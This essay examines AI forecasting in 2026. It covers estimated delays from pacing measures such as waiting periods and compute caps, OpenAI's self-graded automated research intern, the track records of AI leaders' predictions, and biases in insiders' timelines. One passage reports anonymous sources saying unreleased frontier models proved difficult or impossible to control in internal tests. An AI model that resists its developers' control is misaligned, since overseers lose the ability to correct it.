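The AI Futures Project has a computer model of how research speeds up as AI does more of it. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the model to estimate the effect of Amodei's measures on two milestones: a superhuman AI researcher, which would fully automate AI research, and a "top-expert-dominating" AI, which could do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a stricter measure, which would let a company use at most 15% of its computing power to make AI more capable.

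| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automated AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Most white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90 day wait | Automated AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
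| 60–90 day wait | Most white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges. He assumed that the 60–90 day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which he called generous. He also assumed that the 14-day wait would stay in force throughout the period of rapid progress, although Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Gould and Bostock's results agree well with his but are not independent evidence, because an error in the shared model would affect both.

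The six-week delay gains so little because it stops only pretraining. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas, so they will have a better method when pretraining begins in January. Lifland thinks 2–3 days is a slight underestimate.

A waiting period delays research only slightly, for a similar reason. Researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Suppose AI multiplies the speed of research by a factor that doubles every six months. With a 60-day wait, researchers work at about 80% of the speed the newest model would allow, so a year's progress takes about 15 months. With a 14-day wait, they work at about 95% of that speed and lose roughly three weeks a year.

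If the multiplier doubled every two months instead, a 60-day wait would halve the speed of research. The same wait therefore delays research more as progress accelerates, which helps explain why Lifland's estimates are longer for the later milestone. This also fits Amodei's description of the waiting period, quoted by Gould and Bostock, as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

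A cap on computing power applies to all research on capabilities, whichever models the researchers use. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to this research, so capping that share at 15% would cut it to about a quarter of its former level. By the formula used earlier for investment, a fourfold cut sets research back about 15 months if computing power triples every year, which is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap with a waiting period, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more effect later.

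In September Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not achieve this. If the delay grew in proportion to the waiting period, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of almost six months. Amodei's proposed law leaves room for that, since it would let a government agency substantially extend the initial 60 to 90 days.

People also disagree about whether a year or two would be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an international agreement. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about the lead. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and argues that this matters more than being a few months ahead in research.

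The estimates also leave out how others might respond to Anthropic's example. The announcement could gain far more time than the measures do by themselves if OpenAI and Google copied Anthropic, or if Congress made the voluntary wait compulsory, but it might gain none if competitors used the six weeks to catch up.

### A forecast that assumes no slowdown

On November 10, 2026, all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

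The main reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

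Others dispute both the input and the model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster will also buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting this separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant of the project's model in which AI learns only slowly to judge whether an experimental result will be valuable in practice. This change moves the date for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029, a 20-month shift that is larger than the effect of any measure in the table.

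Lifland and colleagues state that their forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This assumption suits their purpose, because they want readers to prevent the forecast from coming true. In the same post they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Allowing for the chance that people would listen would have pushed their date later and made the warning sound less urgent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and notes that collective action to slow down would lengthen all these timelines.

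The AI Futures Project has also described what could happen if people do slow down. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which it presents as a recommendation and not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario starts from a later date, so it does not complete the November forecast.

If nobody slows down, the end of 2027 will be a fair test of the November forecast, but a strict cap in January would make a missed date much harder to interpret.

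## How accurate the developers' forecasts have been

The dates for some of the developers' forecasts have already arrived. In the clearest case, OpenAI said on a livestream on October 28, 2025, that it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, it announced that it had reached the first goal.

### OpenAI's research intern

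Altman was cautious when he set the goals. He called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have the intern in time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, and he wrote on X that the company "may totally fail". The Information, however, described the dates as a "very specific prediction" by Pachocki. Altman also spoke of a prediction once OpenAI had reached the first goal. On September 29, he told developers that the company had predicted a year earlier that it would get there within 12 months, according to *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026). If OpenAI had missed the date, he could have pointed out that he had only called it plausible.

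OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as an AI system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified pieces of research, some of them long enough to keep an experienced person busy for a few days.

Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its researchers use AI agents. At the start of 2026, the median user among them made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median user used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Each researcher who ran experiments was also running more of them than at any time since January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown.

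The figure of 3.1 measures how long agents run. A researcher who keeps four agents busy for a little over six hours adds 3.1 agent-workdays to the total, even if all four agents fail. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the figure as three days of research output for each human day, which is a much stronger claim. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes it more accurately as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

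Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed their tasks and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI published new estimates in November, using an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without any human help:

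| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone.

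People still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of what the agents produce is high-level planning.

Whether this counts as an intern depends on how often the system must succeed and how much help it may have, which the definition doesn't specify. An agent that needs a person to step in half the time still works "under human direction". But if the standard is unaided success on most day-long tasks, OpenAI had not reached its goal even by October. The table's estimates also cover only tasks of up to eight hours, while the definition includes tasks that take a few days.

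OpenAI's earlier wording was a little more demanding than its September definition. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, from March 2026, called the planned system an "autonomous" intern and quoted Pachocki as saying people could "delegate" tasks of a few days to it. Altman had also said it would run on hundreds of thousands of AI chips, while the September definition mentions no scale. Pachocki may have had the same system in mind throughout, since human interns also work under direction.

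### What a self-graded success is worth

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. This matters when judging OpenAI's foresight.

Suppose that good forecasters are right about 80% of their dated claims and poor ones about 40%. If an independent judge rules that a claim came true, the odds that the forecaster is a good one double, because good forecasters are right twice as often. Now suppose that forecasters grade themselves and interpret three quarters of their failures generously enough to count them as successes. Good forecasters will then report success 95% of the time and poor ones 85%, so a reported success raises the odds that the forecaster is a good one by only about 12%. OpenAI may have graded itself strictly, but a reader who knows only that it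 reported success can't tell.

A strict outside judge would not solve the other problem, which is that OpenAI knew about its unreleased models when it chose the date and could move staff and chips towards the goal if work fell behind. OpenAI reached the goal despite pausing part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that either the schedule included some spare time or the goal was somewhat loosely defined.

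Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of the years up to 2026 in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI. *AI 2027*, which he wrote with colleagues, credits it with anticipating models that reason step by step, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He could not have brought any of this about himself, so the scenario is better evidence of foresight than OpenAI's intern is. But it is a single case, and people remember it partly because it turned out well.

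OpenAI's figures are much more useful as evidence of progress because they compare the same company at different times. Agents' unaided success on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled in seven months. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents.

METR, which is independent of OpenAI, has tested models that anyone can use. From those tests, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research requires are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Their finding makes OpenAI's announcement hard to dismiss as marketing, but it does not settle whether the company has an intern.

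The goal for March 2028 may be harder to judge. Altman said he wanted to define a true automated researcher "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, but descriptions of the goal already differ. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, expects a system that handles entire research projects by itself. Kahn describes one that sets its own research questions and needs less supervision. The Decoder reports a plan for many agents that together solve complex problems in mathematics, physics, biology and politics. A system that ran machine-learning projects from start to finish would meet Harvey's description but fall far short of The Decoder's.

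Anyone who plans to judge in 2028 whether OpenAI has met its goal should therefore choose a test now. One possibility is the share of month-long research projects that its system completes without help, as judged by people outside the company. They should also decide in advance how to treat a deliberate delay. Pachocki wrote in September that he expects and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace, but OpenAI's stated goal makes no allowance for them.

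### The records of individual leaders

In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The first deadline passed that September. In October he said the 90% figure had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with.

The forecast was wrong about programming in general. Google uses AI more than most companies do, and in April 2025 its chief executive said AI produced somewhat over 30% of its new code. For the forecast to come true, that share would have had to almost triple in five months, at Google and everywhere else. The forecast may have been roughly right about Anthropic, but it wasn't limited to Anthropic's code.

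The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much of the work it does. Amodei said in the same talk that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions. Even if AI writes 90% of the code, an engineer can spend a whole day on those tasks and on checking the result.

Musk's forecast was more clearly wrong. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Four months after that date, the best model METR had measured succeeded 80% of the time only on software tasks that take an expert up to an hour and a half. An AI smarter than any human ought to be at least that reliable on programming tasks that take an expert an afternoon.

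At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that such an AI might arrive by the end of the year and would come no later than 2027, and he repeated the forecast in August. He made a similar forecast about cars in April 2019, when he expected Tesla to have more than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020. Someone who keeps predicting that an event is one or two years away will eventually be right if it happens at all, so if Musk's forecast does come true, that will be little evidence of good judgement.

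At least one of Altman's forecasts proved too cautious. He also wrote, when setting out OpenAI's research goals in October 2025, that its systems might make small new discoveries in 2026 and that "in 2028 we could be looking at big ones". In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million reward. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. On a reasonable reading, the small discoveries Altman forecast arrived on time and the big ones more than a year early. Todd adds that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict this progress in mathematics, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry's promises, had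 called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

The table adds three forecasts from earlier sections that will come due within weeks or months.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Made | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | AI smarter than any single human | April 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed in general; true at Anthropic, according to him |
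| Altman | Small new discoveries by AI | October 2025 | 2026 | Came true |
| Altman | Big discoveries by AI | October 2025 | 2028 | Came true early |
| OpenAI | Automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Altman | OpenAI declares AGI internally | August 2026 | December 2026 | Open |
| Amodei | AI does all software developers' work | January 2026 | January 2027 | Open |
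| Anthropic | Powerful AI | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Open |

These are prominent claims rather than a random sample, so they can't give a reliable success rate, but they do show that insiders can err in both directions. Two of the three open forecasts are far more ambitious than the ones that came true. For example, Amodei's powerful AI has to excel in most fields, whereas Altman's forecast of small discoveries only required AI to do something new in one field.

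### Insiders compared with everyone else

Todd, who has argued since early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, compared several groups' forecasts with the progress of the previous 18 months. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Readers who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

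The stretch factor is the time an event took divided by the time the forecaster predicted it would take. Todd's rule amounts to a stretch factor between one and three. He arrived at it after seeing what happened, and the range is wide enough that outcomes would easily fall within it. The rule also describes forecasts of several months, so it doesn't directly show whether a three-year forecast will stretch by the same proportion.

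Much of Todd's evidence about the other groups comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI scientists, economists, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public about the future of AI. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and has scored his own answers. His forecasts for two hard tests were higher than most but still far too low.

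| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% at end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most panellists) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

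Companies report this kind of revenue at an annual rate, by scaling the latest month or quarter up to a year. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He and most other panellists were right to expect little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

Forecasters in one survey underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the survey, which opened on April 20, 2026. Respondents forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published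 a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so nearly all the progress that these groups expected in eight months had already happened.

The same panel expects AGI much later than the insiders do. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, expects it in 2050. Superforecasters say 2047. Because these dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen, the year by which experts think AGI more likely than not is later, at about the 63rd percentile of their dates, which falls between 2050 and 2065.

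Part of the gap comes from how the panel defines AGI, so people whose forecasts for 2026 were too slow are not necessarily too slow about AGI. Under the panel's definition, AGI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Someone could expect AI to ace every mathematics test by 2027 and still think that standard is decades away.

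A survey of 421 people allows a test of this. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains progress in AI, asked them to forecast AI progress by the end of that year, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, analysed the results. The respondents heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and most were not leaders of AI companies. Nearly three quarters reported some experience working on or studying AI, usually five years or less. But their timelines resembled those of the insiders, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

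| Test | Score when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts for a year of rapid change, and some were too high while others were too low. Some respondents had a slightly easier task than the second column suggests, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record to 24% and AI Digest added new reference scores several weeks into the survey.

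The respondents' revenue forecasts were less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined yearly revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. AI Digest had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion; the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, because revenue grew almost fivefold. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

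Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate. The group with longer timelines did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Accuracy about next year's test scores therefore didn't indicate which group had the better date for human-level AI. This is a reason not to treat an insider's accurate short-term forecasts as support for that insider's AGI date, or to dismiss the experts' 2050 date because they underestimated METR's results.

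Outsiders made the largest single error on record here. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium problem. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054, nearly 30 years away. OpenAI announced such a solution 21 months after the survey, which gives a stretch factor of about 0.06 measured to that announcement. Todd's own forecast was little better, giving a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to find something new.

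AI progress has been surprisingly close to the rapid pace in *AI 2027*. Todd cites an AI Futures Project estimate that it has been 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, so a development the scenario places a year after its publication would take 13 to 17 months. Revenue has been higher than in the scenario. In September 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's largest AI company.

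The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, so this is another case of forecasters grading their own work, though they did not give themselves a perfect grade. Many of the story's most dramatic events are set in the future, so no one can score them yet. The story was accurate about the run-up to automated AI research, but that supports its account of what follows only if the same reasoning also applies to the later events.

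### Why the scores are hard to read

Those comparisons seem to favour the optimists, but they contain fewer separate successes than the tables suggest, which weakens the evidence. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an index that combines many tests has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster growth would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new.

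A person who expected a return to the old rate would have underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and METR's tasks, and perhaps revenue growth too. A scorer could count that one mistaken assumption as four errors. Company leaders who expected the faster rate to continue were likewise right about a single assumption. They may have been right because they could see their next models, or because they are usually optimistic and this time happened to be correct.

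The choice of period matters for the same reason. Progress was unusually fast during Todd's 18 months, which makes anyone who habitually predicts early dates look more accurate. Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Musk's about driverless taxis would both have fared badly in a comparison made in 2021. A stretch factor based on a period of fast progress may not hold in a slower one.

Scoring AGI forecasts now would create the opposite bias, because until a milestone arrives, only forecasts of early dates can fail. Suppose that 41 people each name a different year from 2020 to 2060, and that AGI arrives in 2028. At the end of 2026, seven of them have been wrong and nobody has been right. Those seven include the people who said 2025 and 2026, whose forecasts will turn out to be off by only three years and two years. The person who said 2060 will be off by 32 years but has not yet been proven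 wrong.

The forecasts people remember are also a biased sample. Journalists tend to revisit bold forecasts that failed, and companies tend to repeat ones that succeeded, as Altman did in front of 2,500 developers. Hardly anyone goes back to a cautious forecast that was slightly off. To measure a leader's accuracy, someone would have to collect all of the leader's dated claims before they came due, including the dull ones, and record what would count as success for each. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does this for its members by asking everyone the same questions at the same time, whereas chief executives choose their own questions and can keep quiet when they are unsure.

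Even a fixed question can end up without an answer when a developer controls the outcome. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in four areas. OpenAI raised three: cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It removed the fourth, persuasion, from its safety framework in April 2025, so that question has no answer. For the other three, respondents' median probabilities were 60%, 65% and 30%. Their average squared error was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. With only three questions, one different decision by OpenAI could have made their score better than 0.25.

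The survey also shows that developers can push a benchmark score towards their forecast but can't guarantee reaching it. Many laboratories tune their models to do well on SWE-Bench Verified, and Epoch AI notes that some people's whole job is to raise the score. A laboratory that forecast 90% on this test could assign more staff to it, which performative prediction would class as steering rather than learning. Despite all that effort, the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, below the 88% that the survey's respondents had expected.

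A customer who wants to know whether OpenAI will have an automated researcher by March 2028 has little reason to care whether the company reached its first goal through foresight or hard work, since either would be some reason to expect it to succeed again. The difference matters more to a legislator considering a limit on the computing power that companies may use for such research. If OpenAI met its date by moving people and chips to the task, a limit on chips could delay the next goal. If it only predicted the whole field's progress correctly, a limit that applied to OpenAI alone would leave other companies to reach the milestone at about the same time.

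## What insiders know and what biases their forecasts

A good forecasting record doesn't by itself show whether insiders know more than other people or are just more optimistic. To separate the two, we can ask what people learn by working at a laboratory, and how wrong people with a similar stake in the outcome have been in fields where researchers have measured their errors.

### What a job at a laboratory reveals

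In *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck compares having a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, with access to its secrets, to having a crystal ball that reveals everything an outside researcher will know some months from now. Buck guesses that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead, and the company staff Buck asked gave similar answers.

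Insiders have sometimes known about new models many months before the public. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and it kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. Competition has since shortened such delays. For example, Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model one month after staff began using it.

Employees also know less than outsiders may imagine. They mainly see their own company's secrets, and only some of those. The people who built ChatGPT were unprepared for its success, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 surprised staff at American laboratories.

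Buck's 2.5-month figure is a limited guide to timelines. Buck talks to lab staff regularly, so an ordinary reader is further behind than that. Buck also valued information by how much it helps make AI safe. The most useful secrets by that measure concern how companies train models to behave, and they may reveal little about when AGI will arrive.

Seeing evidence a few months early looks far too small an advantage to explain why Hassabis expects AGI within three years while the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel says 2050. But a few months of news can occasionally move a forecast by much more than that. Kokotajlo's date for a superhuman AI researcher moved at least a year closer between August and November 2026, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Employees who had already seen the same evidence could have changed their forecasts sooner.

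If insiders learn things first, outsiders' dates should move towards theirs as the information comes out. The record is mixed. Over the year to February 2026, the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved about two years later, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. This took it further from insiders' dates. But in the autumn several prominent outsiders moved closer to insiders' dates, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

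### Models the public has not seen

Buck expected insiders' information advantage to shrink at first and then grow. If one company's AI speeds up its research enough to put it safely ahead, the company will feel less pressure to release its best models, so outsiders will know less about AI progress at the time when that information is most important.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees want to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones.

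The sources were anonymous, and Mills gives no measurement of the gap. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

The gap appears to have been smaller in the summer. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily but the company did not plan to release. Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, though a smaller one than Mythos had been earlier in the year. The gap could have widened since then because research sped up or because safety problems delayed releases. Delayed releases would put insiders further ahead of the public even if AGI were no closer.

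Researchers disagreed about whether companies would hold back their best models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who answered this question clearly, half expected companies to keep models that could do AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. Those who expected secrecy thought that a public model would help competitors and that serving customers would use up computing power needed for research. A startup founder countered that holding a model back is expensive for companies that "need to raise another $20 billion every year".

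Outside evaluators can narrow the gap, but readers then have to trust them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR, which saw that evidence, estimated the acceleration at about twofold but still would not have been surprised by 1.3-fold or threefold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

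### Whether employees expect AGI sooner than outsiders

Surveys have found surprisingly little difference between the forecasts of people who work in the AI industry and everyone else's, though they should differ if working in the industry either informs people or biases them. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, collected forecasts from 339 experts and found that industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists gave similar answers. On average, the experts gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would look most like a "rapid" scenario. Of the three scenarios offered, this was the closest to what laboratory leaders were predicting.

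Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 27 professionals from companies developing or applying frontier models, along with other groups, between October 2025 and February 2026. They too found that differences between groups were small compared with disagreement within each one. They mostly report the industry staff's answers combined with those of 25 policy specialists, which could hide a distinctive view among the staff. Even so, the combined group, like the economists, thought rapid progress was the least likely of three scenarios.

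Field and colleagues found that researchers at frontier laboratories took the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs ever better AI, more seriously than academics did. But only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts and recommendations.

These results can be consistent if the earliest dates come from leaders and staff at a few frontier laboratories rather than from the industry as a whole. All three studies ended months before METR's report on Anthropic, and employees who saw the acceleration from inside may have changed their minds since.

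### Money

Shares in an AI lab are worth more if investors expect AGI soon, so developers' financial interest usually biases the AGI dates they publish toward earlier ones, though it may not change what they privately believe.

Economists have measured a similar conflict of interest among stock analysts. An investment bank may earn fees from selling a company's shares to the public while its analysts advise investors on whether to buy them. In 1999 Roni Michaely and Kent Womack compared analysts' advice on companies that had recently gone public. Investors did not fully allow for the bias, and over the next year the shares that unconnected analysts recommended did about 18 percentage points better than those recommended by analysts at the bank that had handled the sale.

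A year earlier, Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols had shown that the bias depended on the type of forecast. Analysts whose bank worked for the company gave it more favourable recommendations and higher long-term growth forecasts than unconnected analysts. But their forecasts of earnings, which investors can soon check, were not generally higher. If AI insiders behave the same way, financial interest will distort their forecasts of when AGI will arrive more than their forecasts of next year's revenue. An accurate revenue forecast would then be little reason to trust the same person's date for AGI.

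The parallel is imperfect because companies can choose their banks. A company may hire the bank whose analysts already think most highly of it, and those analysts would then be too optimistic even if nobody had pressured them.

Researchers could test whether money affects AI developers' timelines by comparing the same developers' forecasts before and after they sell their shares, or by comparing what they tell investors with what they write in anonymous surveys. If money is making their timelines shorter, they should forecast later dates when they no longer stand to gain. Researchers would need to know what shares each developer owns, which is usually private.

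Former employees offer a rough version of this test. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. (OpenAI later said it would not take them.) He still gave some of the earliest dates for AGI. So money can't be the only reason for early dates, but he may have picked up some of his other reasons at OpenAI or before he joined. He also now leads a group that would attract less attention if AGI seemed far away.

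### Believers who choose to join

If optimists are more likely to join laboratories, as O hEigeartaigh suggested, laboratory staff can forecast early dates even if nobody there lies or learns anything new.

Suppose 1,000 researchers expect AGI in different years, spread evenly from 2028 to 2067. Their median date is the end of 2047. Suppose also that 40% of those who expect it by 2037 join a laboratory, but only 10% of the others do. The laboratories then employ 100 people from the first group and 75 from the second, and the median date among these 175 is 2036. Among the researchers who stay outside, it is 2049. The laboratories' median is 11 years earlier than the whole field's, while the outsiders' is less than two years later, because far more people stayed outside.

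Real outsiders are not neutral either. 80,000 Hours notes that Metaculus forecasters seem unusually interested in AI, and academics who doubted present methods had less reason to leave their universities. Fortune (2025) reported that more than three quarters of respondents to a survey by a leading AI association were sceptical that scaling up current methods would be enough. Any comparison of insiders with outsiders may therefore leave out the people best placed to judge.

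Asking new recruits for their forecasts on their first day and again a year later would help separate selection from knowledge. Selection would already affect the first forecast, and only the change between the two could come from inside information or colleagues' influence.

### Assumptions that colleagues share

After they join, employees hear one another's arguments every day and may come to treat the same uncertain claims as settled. Amodei used to give every new Anthropic employee *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, according to VandeHei. The book is about scientists racing to build the bomb before an enemy does, and reading it may well affect how employees see their own work.

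Shared assumptions exaggerate whatever view a company starts with, so they can move its forecast dates earlier or later. They probably move dates earlier at a lab that has bet on scaling up current methods, but could have moved them later at one whose leaders doubted scaling, as VandeHei says Hassabis once did.

They also make agreement among insiders less informative. If any two colleagues' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of 100 colleagues' forecasts is about as reliable as the average of three independent ones. A petition with 1,000 signatures from a few laboratories is therefore good evidence of what people there believe but much weaker evidence that they are right.

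According to *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*, the leaders of different AI companies once predicted AGI at similar dates in the late 2020s, but some came to predict powerful systems by the end of 2026 while others expected to wait a decade or more. Part of that spread comes from their different definitions of AGI, so it doesn't prove that they were thinking independently.

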